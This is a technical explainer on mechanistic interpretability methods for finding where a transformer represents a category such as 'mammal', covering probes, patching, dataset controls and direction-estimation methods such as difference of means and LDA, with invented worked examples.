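# Locating category representations such as "mammal" in the transformer residual stream

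## What it means to say where "mammal" is represented

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To do this, it turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and changes that vector step by step. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what information these vectors contain and which parts of the network put it there. Categories are one of its simpler test cases. Linguists call "dog" a hyponym (the narrower term) of "mammal", and "mammal" the hypernym (the broader one). When a model processes "dog", its vectors come to contain the information that a dog is a mammal, and researchers want to know at which step this happens and which parts of the network cause it.

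"Where" can mean several things in the question of where "mammal" is represented, and the answer depends on which is meant. Following one sentence through a transformer helps show why.

### One sentence through the network

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Suppose one receives the text "A dog is a kind of". A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most vocabularies, each of these six common words is a single token. The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row for "dog" is the starting vector at the second position, and at this stage it depends only on the token.

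From here on, each position has its own residual stream, the vector to which every later part of the network adds its output. This vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Their paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this way of describing transformers common. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

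Attention heads move information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the weights $a_{i,j}$ sum to one and determine how much the head takes from each position, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head takes from those vectors and in what form it adds it. At the final token, "of", a head might put nearly all its weight on "dog" and add a transformed part of the "dog" vector to the vector at "of". The sum runs only over the current position and earlier ones, so the vector at "dog" can draw only on "A" and "dog".

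An MLP layer acts on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at that position, applies a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result back to the stream. A neuron that responds to "dog", "horse" and "whale" could therefore add the same "mammal" vector at all three words.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at "of" into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax then converts the logits to probabilities for the next token.

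Since heads and MLP layers only ever add, the vector at position $i$ after layer $L$ is a plain sum:

$$x_i^{L} = e_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} \text{head}_i^{\,l,h} + \text{mlp}_i^{\,l}\Big)$$

with $e_i$ the embedding, $\text{head}_i^{\,l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\text{mlp}_i^{\,l}$ the output of that layer's MLP. This equation is what makes localisation possible at all. Take any unit-length vector $v$ and form its dot product with both sides, and the projection of the stream onto $v$ splits into one share per component, with no remainder. To use invented numbers: if "dog" has a projection of 5.0 onto a "mammal" direction after layer 10, the accounts might show 1.2 from the embedding, 3.1 from the MLP in layer 4 and 0.7 from everything else. The accounts balance just as well for a random direction, though, so a tidy breakdown is no evidence that $v$ has anything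 to do with mammals.

Before each component and before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides a copy of the stream by a scale that depends on the whole vector. (LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but the RMSNorm in Llama 2 and many later models does not.) The stream itself is still exactly the sum of the writes, but the effect of any one write on a later component or a logit depends on everything else in the stream. Researchers therefore often fix the scale at its value in the run and treat the normalisation as linear.

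### Why researchers look for a direction

Most work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features, meaning properties of the input that people can interpret, as directions in the space of internal vectors. Nothing so far implies that "mammal" has such a direction. Single coordinates are a poor place to look for "mammal" because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

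*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses the hypothesis as $h = \sum_i c_i$, where the hidden state $h$ is a sum of one vector $c_i$ per concept. Under this hypothesis, the vector at "dog" would be something like the sum of a "mammal" vector, a "pet" vector, a "singular noun" vector and many others, and the same "mammal" vector would be part of the sum at "whale".

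That assumption is strong, and it fails for some features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small (2019) and Mistral 7B (2023) represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version still stands, but Lee and colleagues object that it is too hard to refute, since one can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the claim doesn't cover. They propose making the claim about one feature at a time and stating the model, the location inside it and the set of inputs. An example is "A linear readout separates mammal nouns from other animal nouns after layer 8 of this model, on these 400 words", which can be tested and found false, whereas "Llama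 3 represents categories linearly" is too loose to refute.

"Linear" can also mean three different things, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*: the differences between matched words ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") may all point the same way; a weighted sum of the vector's entries may predict the concept; or adding a vector may change the concept in the output without changing other concepts. Matched pairs suit gender better than "mammal", because it's unclear what the non-mammal counterpart of a dog would be. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) estimated vectors in Gemma and Llama 3 without needing such pairs, for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

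The weights that predict a concept and the vector that changes it are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make this point by rescaling one coordinate. Doubling its values doubles the difference between the average mammal and non-mammal vectors in that coordinate, but the readout weight has to halve to give the same prediction. So finding weights that detect "mammal" does not by itself show that any component adds a vector in the direction of those weights.

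### Three tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. For example, a researcher could collect the vectors at the noun after layer 8 for 200 mammals and 200 other animals, train a linear classifier on most of them, and test whether it classifies the rest correctly.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run and measures the change in output. For example, a researcher could run the model on "A trout is a kind of", replace the layer-8 vector for "trout" with the one for "dog" from another run, and check whether the logit for "mammal" rises relative to the logit for "fish".

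Ablation means replacing a component's output, or just the part of it along a given direction, with zero, an average or a value from another input. For example, one might replace the layer-4 MLP's output at the token "dog" with its average over many nouns and measure how much the logit of "mammal" drops.

### Four claims in one sentence

Now take a typical finding: "the model represents *mammal* at layer 8". It could be any of the following.

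- Someone can read the category from the vector at that place.
- A particular component wrote the category there.
- Later components use it in producing the output.
- The stream keeps it in a stable form from one layer to the next.

Lee and colleagues define two of the things it can mean to say that a category is represented at a location. The category is linearly readable there if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ make $Wx + b$ predict it from the vector $x$ at that location, with an average error below a chosen tolerance over a stated set of inputs. The model uses the category if a specified change to $x$ causes the matching change in the output. They criticize the literature for often conflating the two. Their definitions don't specify which component wrote the category information to that location, or whether the same $W$ would still work five layers later.

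A category can be readable at a layer even if no head or MLP layer wrote it. For example, a probe on "dog" might succeed at layer 6 because the embedding of "dog" already lay on the mammal side of the boundary. A probe may also have picked up a related property, such as "pet" or "furry thing". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat this as a matter of specificity as well as sensitivity: a direction that responds to dogs and horses must also respond to whales and bats, but not to penguins, before it can be labelled "mammal".

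One component can write the category into the residual stream and a later one can cancel it. Suppose the layer-4 MLP adds 3 units along the mammal direction at "dog" and a head in layer 9 adds −3. A measurement along that direction at layer 12 won't detect the MLP's contribution. A component can also write along the direction without distinguishing mammals from anything else, as the MLP would if it added the same 3 units for "dog", "trout" and "hammer".

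The difference between what a probe can read and what the model uses gets the most attention in the literature, and rightly. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers in the hidden layers, an apt comparison because a thermometer registers heat whether or not anything uses it. If heads at later positions have copied all the information the model uses from the "dog" vector by layer 12, a probe at layer 20 may still read "mammal" from that vector with high accuracy, but replacing the vector at layer 20 would not change the answer.

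A model can also use a category that a linear probe fails to find. If the model stores the category in a curved arrangement, a linear probe at "dog" fails, but patching the whole "dog" vector into the "trout" run still turns "fish" into "mammal". The probe may also be trained on the wrong feature. The standard example, which Lee and colleagues describe, is a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, which on its own would suggest a non-linear representation, but probes for "my disc" versus "your disc" reached 99% on the same model.

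Whether a representation stays stable across layers is another separate question. Whatever a component adds to the stream stays there unless another component cancels it, which is why the stream has been conjectured to serve as a kind of memory. A "mammal" direction written in layer 3 might therefore remain unchanged in the "dog" vector up to the last layer simply because no later component modified it, and it may be that none reads it either. A model might also use the category but keep moving it to new directions. For example, an MLP in layer 10 could read "mammal" from the direction used in layer 5 and write the same information along a different one. A probe fitted at layer 5 would then stop working by layer 15, even though "mammal" was in the vector throughout. This could happen in practice, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that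 directions can drift across layers.

Later layers sometimes read features from the same subspaces that earlier layers write them to. *Talking Heads* (2024) traced a mechanism of this kind in two language models, one of them GPT-2, using subspaces of only a few dimensions. The mechanism suppresses certain items in a context and doesn't involve categories, so the paper shows that such channels exist but leaves open whether one carries "mammal".

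### At the noun, or at the end of the sentence

"Where" can also refer to token position. Because attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, the vector at "dog" is the same whether the text continues "is a kind of" or "bit the postman". If "mammal" is readable there, the network computed it without using any later words about kinds or categories.

The vector at "of", by contrast, is used to rank possible next words. A model may well rank "animal" above "mammal", "pet" and "canine" even though the category is plainly readable at "dog", so a low logit for "mammal" is weak evidence that the category is missing at the noun. A model can also predict "mammal" when the category is missing at the noun. In "A blick has fur and nurses its young, so a blick is a kind of", the vector at the first "blick" can't hold the category, because it is computed only from a made-up word and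 the article before it. A capable model should still rank "mammal" highly at the end.

How the two positions are connected is an open question in each case. Attention heads at "of" could copy the category from "dog", or they could copy only which animal it is, with an MLP at the final position then producing "mammal". In the second case, the category is readable at "dog" but plays no part in the answer. Lee and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Merullo and colleagues tried to predict the final vector for an answer word from the subject's middle-layer vector with one linear map. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for relations whose two words often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but failed for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. "Dog" might therefore connect to "mammal" linearly and "pangolin" might not, but this would need to be tested.

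The theory behind category directions mostly concerns the point where the model predicts the next token. Park and colleagues start from the vector that the unembedding matrix maps to next-token scores, and the follow-up work on hierarchies describes its example concept as whether the *output* is about an animal. Lee and colleagues stress that the theory's guarantees hold only for the last layer. Yet experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why. A direction derived from the unembedding therefore bears on what the model is about to write. To make a claim about "dog" at its own position in layer 8, a researcher has to estimate the direction from vectors taken there or show that the unembedding direction agrees with it.

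## Choosing the words, the sentences and the behaviour to measure

A direction estimated from vectors at "dog" depends heavily on the words the researcher compares "dog" with. If the researcher subtracts the average vector for ten tools from the average vector for ten mammals, the result may point towards "mammal". It may just as well point towards "animal", "living thing" or "has legs", since each of these separates the two lists. The results of any patching or ablation experiment that uses the direction are then ambiguous in the same way.

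### What each contrast isolates

| Mammals (dog, whale, bat) compared with | Properties that could separate the two lists |
|---|---|
| hammer, chair, violin | living thing, animal, vertebrate, mammal |
| oak, fern, moss | animal, vertebrate, mammal |
| bee, crab, snail | vertebrate, mammal |
| sparrow, eagle, penguin | mammal, or simply "not a bird" |
| sparrow, lizard and shark together | mammal, or something most mammals on the list share, such as fur |

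The last row is the best one for estimating a "mammal" direction. Distant contrasts such as "hammer" are still useful for checking the result. If the direction places "hammer" beside "dog", it has probably captured "not a bird" rather than "mammal". If "sparrow" projects halfway between "hammer" and "dog", the direction probably contains some "animal" as well as "mammal".

### Dolphins and bats

Dogs, horses and cows resemble one another, so a direction for "furry animal with four legs" could pass every check so far. Dolphins and bats separate taxonomy (membership of the biological class) from resemblance, because a dolphin looks like a shark and a bat flies like a swallow. The design also needs non-mammals that share a visible trait with typical mammals, such as lizards and tortoises, which have four legs. A "mammal" direction should rank "dolphin" above "tortoise", and a "four-legged animal"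 direction should do the opposite.

Language models mix up category membership and similarity. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models questions like "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The made-up property keeps the model from relying on known facts about robins. For each category, half of the non-members were very similar to it and half very dissimilar, according to a measure built from people's odd-one-out judgements. On that measure, "bee" (0.92) is closer to "bird" than "penguin" (0.82) is. The models answered 79–85% of these pairs correctly, but their preference for "yes" rose with similarity (correlations of 0.59 to 0.68).

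Rodriguez and colleagues then trained a method to find a subspace where swapping the contents between two inputs changes the answer. When the training data contained only similar members and dissimilar non-members, the method could succeed by finding either taxonomy or similarity. Its accuracy dropped substantially on a test set with the pairing reversed (dissimilar members and similar non-members). Accuracy also dropped after training on balanced data, from 85% on balanced test items to 67% on reversed ones in Gemma 2 9B. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models entangle taxonomy with similarity. But some of the drop may come from the models' own mistakes on hard items, because the score compares the output with the correct taxonomy.

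Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) ran into the same trouble with dolphins in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, which fitted linear maps from a word's vector to its category. In Llama 3.1 8B, their method correctly placed "dolphin" in Cetacea (the whales and dolphins) but then chose "fish" at the next level up. They had kept only relations that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the error seems to come from the linear readout.

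### Other ways for the lists to differ

Differences in word frequency are easy to overlook. "Dog" is far more common than "newt", and a classifier may pick up on that alone. Pairing each mammal with a non-mammal of similar frequency helps prevent this. Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, matched words in a similar way for BLESS, a dataset of 200 concrete nouns and words related to them. For each related word, they drew a random control with the same part of speech and a frequency within one logarithmic unit. They also tested how far frequency alone would reproduce their results. This baseline is worth copying, because if frequency alone separates the mammals from the contrast words, the lists need redoing.

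The number of tokens in each word also matters. "Dog" is usually a single token, while "pangolin" may be several. Attention heads have to combine the pieces of a long word at its last token, so the category may appear there in a later layer just because the word was split. A piece can also indicate the category by itself, as "fish" might at the end of "catfish". Keeping only single-token words avoids both problems but discards many examples. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) searched for the circuit behind a model's choice between animate and inanimate nouns. Requiring single tokens in all four of its models reduced its sentence pairs from 16,305 to 9,532. The rule also tends to remove rare animals first. Matching the two lists on token count is less restrictive.

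A word's representation also reflects the contexts the word usually appears in. A direction estimated from "cow" and "sheep" against "tuna" and "salmon" could capture the difference between farming and fishing instead of the one between mammals and fish, so both lists should mix pets, farm animals, wild animals and animals eaten as food. The sentences should be identical up to the noun, because the vector at the noun depends on everything before it.

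"Bat" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a piece of sports equipment. BLESS avoids ambiguous nouns, but a study that needs bats can make the animal sense clear with a frame such as "At night the zookeeper fed the bat", provided every other animal gets the same frame. That frame doesn't work for hammers, so the far contrast between mammals and tools needs a second frame that is used for both.

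The prompt itself can also supply the category. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, a patching study of the layers at which narrow and broad concepts appear, took noun vectors from sentences such as "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric". The vector at "turmeric" may contain "spice" only because an attention head copied it from earlier in the sentence. Sakata and colleagues put five worked examples before each test word, and these examples list category names. That is acceptable for testing whether a model can recover a hierarchy, but a study of where a network gets "mammal" from "dog" alone should not put "mammal" or a description of one before the noun.

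Typicality is harder to remove. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word examples that 105 language models gave for everyday categories with people's first answers. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of the people's. For fruit, 14% of people answered "orange" first, compared with only 3 of the models' 828 answers. Models also seem to follow finer degrees of typicality. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study in Italian, Llama 3.1 70B was almost 20% more accurate at picking the more typical of two category members when they differed a lot in typicality than when they differed little.

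Both studies measured outputs, so they don't show that the vector at "otter" represents "mammal" less strongly than the vector at "dog". They do raise the possibility that a direction estimated from dogs, horses and cows represents "typical mammal" rather than just "mammal". Both lists should therefore include typical and atypical members, as BLESS does with "robin" and "penguin", and the researcher should plot each mammal's projection onto the direction against its typicality, leaving out the non-mammals.

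### Why whole families have to stay out of training

Suppose a researcher collects 50 sentences for each animal, trains a probe on 40 of them and tests it on the other 10. Every test animal then also appears in training, so the probe can succeed by memorising which words name mammals.

A small invented example shows how far this can go. Let the vector at each word be the sum of a part shared by its family and a part of its own, with no "mammal" part at all:

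$$x_{\text{dog}} = f_{\text{canine}} + s_{\text{dog}}, \qquad x_{\text{eagle}} = f_{\text{raptor}} + s_{\text{eagle}}$$

All the parts have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The training words are "dog" and "fox" against "eagle" and "hawk", and the probe's weights are simply the sum of the mammal vectors minus the sum of the bird vectors:

$$w = 2f_{\text{canine}} + s_{\text{dog}} + s_{\text{fox}} - 2f_{\text{raptor}} - s_{\text{eagle}} - s_{\text{hawk}}$$

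A positive score means "mammal".

| Test word | Score |
|---|---|
| "dog" in a new sentence | 3 |
| "wolf", new word from a familiar family | 2 |
| "whale", new family | 0 |
| "sparrow", new family | 0 |

Holding out sentences gives a perfect result, and so does holding out the word "wolf". Only the tests on "whale" and "sparrow" show that these vectors contain nothing that mammals share. Real vectors are noisier and their parts overlap, but a residual stream with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for this kind of memorising.

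The split therefore has to be by family or order, for instance with all canines, all whales and dolphins, and all bats taking turns as the test set. "Puppy", "poodle" and "hound" belong in the same set as "dog". The contrast words should be grouped in the same way, with all raptors kept together and all sharks kept together. Five thousand sentences about mammals from 12 families are closer to 12 independent observations than to 5,000, so error bars should come from resampling families.

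Sakata and colleagues split their hierarchies even higher up, training on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. This suits their question of whether a general map from members to categories carries over to new branches. A "mammal" probe needs some mammals to train on, so the whole mammal branch can't be held out for testing. For the same reason, they had to include some of the test data when training one of their baselines, an ordinary linear classifier.

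Word overlap is easy to miss in data built from templates. Punzo and colleagues started with 20,000 sentence pairs, but these came from ten groups of 20 nouns, ten verbs that suit a human agent and ten that suit a physical cause. The sentences used to find the circuit could therefore share nouns and verbs with those used to evaluate it. Punzo and colleagues say that splits without this overlap would be a stronger test.

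### Where the categories come from

WordNet is the usual source of words, because it is large and arranges nouns in many levels. Those levels don't always match everyday categories. Almeida and colleagues found "yolk" and "repast" directly under "food", where most people would expect something like "dish". WordNet also contains very technical terms, such as "gymnosperm" and "oscine", which Baroni and Lenci drew from it. These problems matter little for membership of "mammal", since biology determines which animals belong. They matter more for claims about the order of levels, because a model may never use a level that exists mainly for taxonomists. WordNet also can't be used to measure typicality because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, words at the same level all come out equally similar to a broader category.

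BLESS has cleaner nouns, but its classes don't match the category "mammal". Its largest class, with 21 nouns, is "ground mammal", while sea mammals share the class "water animal" with fish. A probe trained with these classes as labels will learn to classify sea mammals as non-mammals. Baroni and Lenci also list an average of 6.7 hypernyms for each noun, which are a better starting point for new labels. With only 200 nouns, most of them not mammals, BLESS is too small to be the only source.

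Language models can also arrange lists. Almeida and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 sort WordNet nouns into trees four levels deep, and they preferred these trees partly because a model would be more likely to recognise the levels. This is risky when the question is whether models contain such a hierarchy, since language models learn from similar text and are likely to agree with one another. Only one annotator checked the dataset, which the paper lists as a limitation along with possible leakage. It seems safer to let a model propose candidates and take the labels from elsewhere. Sakata and colleagues did something close to this when they had GPT-5 suggest names of people and organisations and kept only those found in Wikidata, a public database.

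### What to measure in the output

Patching and ablation experiments need a measure of how much the model's answer changed. The simplest is the change in the logit of "mammal" after "A dog is a kind of". Almeida and colleagues also measured the change in the logit of one answer word. This measure is misleading when an intervention shifts all logits by the same amount. If every logit rises by 2, the logit of "mammal" rises too, but its probability after the softmax stays the same.

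The difference between two logits removes such shared shifts, and it has a direct meaning:

$$\text{logit}(\text{mammal}) - \text{logit}(\text{bird}) = \log\frac{p(\text{mammal})}{p(\text{bird})}$$

The difference between the "mammal" and "bird" logits also rises when "bird" falls and "mammal" does not change, so an intervention that damages only the model's handling of birds would look like support for "mammal". Reporting both logits beside the difference shows when this has happened. The second word should also suit the item. For "dolphin" it should be "fish", because "bird" is not a plausible alternative.

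Averaging over sets of words protects against the quirks of any one word. Punzo and colleagues took the average logit of over 400 nouns for people and subtracted the average logit of over 400 inanimate nouns. They did this partly because a sentence about steering a ship favours "captain" whether or not the model is tracking animacy. For mammals, the sets might be "fur", "milk" and "paws" against "feathers", "scales" and "eggs", although such words again mix resemblance with category membership.

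Large sets of words can also hide the effect that matters. If the logit of one word in a set of 450 rises by 9, the average rises by only 0.02. A shift of 0.05 in the logits of hundreds of words that would never fit the sentence changes the average more. For this reason, Punzo and colleagues considered averaging only the highest-scoring words. They also tried probabilities, but these were bunched together. A change from 0.001 to 0.003 triples a word's probability but is a difference of only 0.002. They rightly chose the measure before searching for the circuit, settling on the full average after comparing the options on their data.

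Yes-or-no questions are another option, but "Is a dog a mammal?" puts the category in the prompt, and a model may be biased towards "yes". Rodriguez and colleagues checked for this bias by changing the property halfway through a question, so that "no" was always correct. The models they tested preferred "no" in 83–98% of these cases.

### What the correct answers leave out

Researchers commonly keep only the items that the model gets right, because it is hard to trace a behaviour that doesn't occur. This filter can remove about half the data. Punzo and colleagues kept 45–50% of their pairs, where guessing would have kept 25%. They acknowledge that their results don't explain the failures or show how common the mechanism is across the full dataset. In Sakata and colleagues' organism data, the filter left 40 to 48 of the 87 middle-level categories, depending on the model.

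For "mammal", filtering out the items a model gets wrong can undo the contrast design. Those items are likely to include dolphins, bats and rare species, and without them taxonomy and resemblance coincide again. Different models also fail on different items, so comparisons between models should use only the items that all of them answered correctly, as Sakata and colleagues did.

It is better to report results with and without the filter and to keep the failures as a separate test set. For example, if a model calls a dolphin a fish, the projection at "dolphin" can show whether the supposed "mammal" direction matches biology or the model's answer.

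## Finding a direction for the category

Suppose a researcher has saved the layer-8 vectors for 200 mammals and 200 other animals. Several methods can turn these vectors into a single "mammal" direction. They make different assumptions and can produce very different directions from the same vectors.

### Difference of means

The simplest method subtracts the average vector of the other animals from the average vector of the mammals:

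$$d=\mu_{\text{mammal}}-\mu_{\text{other}}$$

The method assumes that the two lists differ on average only in category, so that $d$ is what the model adds for mammals. Any other average differences between the lists also become part of $d$.

An invented two-dimensional example shows the method's strengths and weaknesses. Each mammal's vector below is the vector of one of the non-mammals plus (2, 0), which is what this model adds for mammals. The words also vary along the diagonal (1, 1), which might reflect how common each word is.

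| Word | Vector | Projection onto $d$ | Covariance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (5, 3) | 5 | 10 |
| horse | (3.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 13 |
| whale | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 5 |
| bat | (1, −1) | 1 | 8 |
| sparrow | (3, 3) | 3 | 1.5 |
| trout | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| lizard | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| newt | (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.5 |

The averages are (3, 1) for the mammals and (1, 1) for the others, so $d$ = (2, 0), which is exactly right. But $d$ classifies the words poorly. With the cutoff halfway between the averages, where the first coordinate is 2, "bat" counts as a non-mammal and "sparrow" as a mammal, because common words also lie further along $d$.

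Real directions overlap in much the same way. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, each by averaging the differences within ten pairs of antonyms. They used middle layers of two models released in 2024, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. The projections of 360 words onto these directions correlated with people's ratings of the words, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to over 0.8 across directions. But the directions were far from perpendicular. In the smaller model, three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variance among all 32, compared with about 9% if the directions had been perpendicular. When they added one direction to a word's vector, the model's ratings of that word on other scales shifted too, roughly in proportion to how much the directions for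 those scales overlapped with the added one.

They didn't test biological categories, but "mammal" very likely overlaps with "furry" or "warm" in the same way. If so, a component that adds only "furry" would have a positive projection onto "mammal".

### Classifier weights and the covariance correction

A linear classifier is the other obvious source of a direction. Logistic regression models the probability of the category as

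$$P(\text{mammal}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

and picks the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that make the true labels most probable. A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for a boundary with a wide empty margin on either side. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for mammals and −1 for the rest, and $C$ sets the price of a word that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side. Both methods assume that a flat boundary separates the groups, and both take $w$ as the direction.

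A classifier can give weight to coordinates that don't represent the category if they help it separate the groups. In the example, the second coordinate has the same average for both groups, and the model adds nothing there for mammals. A classifier still separates the groups better by giving this coordinate a negative weight, because that cancels the effect of how common the word is. A second problem is that with 400 words and 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate the groups perfectly, even with random labels. The choice of $w$ therefore depends heavily on the penalty, and high training accuracy isn't evidence of a category representation without the controls in the next section.

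Linear discriminant analysis gets a similar correction from a formula:

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{mammal}}-\mu_{\text{other}})$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the groups, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together among words of the same group. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which words vary a lot for unrelated reasons. For the eight invented words,

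$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2.125&1.875\\1.875&2.125\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=(4.25,\,-3.75)$$

The last column of the table gives the resulting scores. The halfway point is now 4.75, and all eight words fall on the correct side of it, though "whale" and "trout" barely do.

This $w$ is the best linear readout if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. When the method fails, the usual cause is too little data. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 covariance matrix estimated from 400 vectors has no inverse. Researchers therefore mix the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix, which is called shrinkage. Full shrinkage reduces the method to the difference of means, so a paper that uses shrinkage should report the amount.

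The choice of direction affects which components appear to write the category. Suppose an MLP layer adds (0, −1) to every noun, which has nothing to do with mammals. With both directions scaled to unit length, the layer's output has a projection of 0 onto $d$ but 0.66 onto the corrected direction. If the layer adds (1, 1) instead, the projections are 1 and 0.09. Each direction gives a false positive that the other mostly avoids. The corrected direction is better for detecting mammals, while the difference of means better describes what the model adds. A claim about what a component writes is safer if it holds for both directions.

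### "Mammal" as "animal" plus something more

None of these formulas explains how the direction for "mammal" should relate to the one for "animal". Park and colleagues derive an answer for the last step of the network, where the logit of each word is the dot product of the final residual-stream vector with that word's unembedding vector. They first centre the unembedding vectors $\gamma(y)$ and rescale them so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction:

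$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y)-E[\gamma]\big)$$

In their definition, a vector represents "animal" if adding it to the final vector makes animal words more probable without changing the odds between unrelated or narrower choices, such as English against French or a mammal against a bird. Adding the "animal" vector changes the logit difference between "dog" and "cat" by the dot product of that vector with $g(\text{dog})-g(\text{cat})$. This change must be zero, so $g(\text{dog})$ and $g(\text{cat})$ must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. The same holds for every pair of animal words. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero.

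Park and colleagues use the common value for animal words, measured along the unit-length direction, as the length of the "animal" vector. Earlier theory gave concepts a direction without a length, and directions alone can't be meaningfully added or subtracted. With lengths, the theory predicts

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

The step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal". For example, this holds for the invented vectors (2, 0, 0) for "animal", (2, 1, 0) for "mammal" and (2, 0, 1) for "bird". The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0). The step from "mammal" to "bird" is (0, −1, 1), which is also perpendicular to "animal". Sibling categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form the corners of a solid shape called a polytope.

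"Mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.8 in this example (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), because both contain the whole "animal" vector. "Mammal direction" can therefore mean either the full vector (2, 1, 0) or the step (0, 1, 0). Comparing mammals with tools gives something like the full vector, while comparing them with other animals removes the "animal" part.

### Testing the geometry

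Park and colleagues tested the theory on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B (2024), with similar results for Llama 3 8B. They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, and estimated a vector for each category $w$ from 70% of its words, using a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

$$\tilde g_w=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}E(g_w)}{\big\|\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}E(g_w)\big\|},\qquad \ell_w=\big(\tilde g_w\cdot E(g_w)\big)\,\tilde g_w$$

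The first part gives the direction and the second gives the length. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when none exists. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the unembedding vectors were randomly shuffled among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0. So the vectors for a category's words do have something in common. But most random words aren't animals, so this test provides little evidence about whether a "mammal" vector separates mammals from birds.

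They also added the plant-to-animal direction to the final vector. This shifted the logit difference between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average, and the difference between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. The shifts for individual mammal–reptile pairs varied a fair amount, however, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Each pair's shift is the same for every input, because it depends only on the added direction and the unembedding vectors. The result therefore describes the output vocabulary rather than how the model processes a sentence.

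The perpendicularity prediction drew the most criticism. For each category, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference, and found values close to 0. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two LessWrong posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that the pattern appears "practically everywhere", even where it should not.

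The critics had a point, though the high dimension is only part of the story. If parent and child were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71, since the difference contains minus the parent. Swapping in random parents did give values far from 0. A more serious problem comes from overlapping word lists. Take 100 unrelated vectors of length one as the "parent" list and 40 of them as the "child" list, and average each list. The dot product of the two averages is

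$$\frac{40}{40\times100}=0.01$$

and the dot product of the parent average with itself is $100/100^2$, also 0.01. The difference between child and parent is therefore exactly perpendicular to the parent, although these vectors mean nothing at all.

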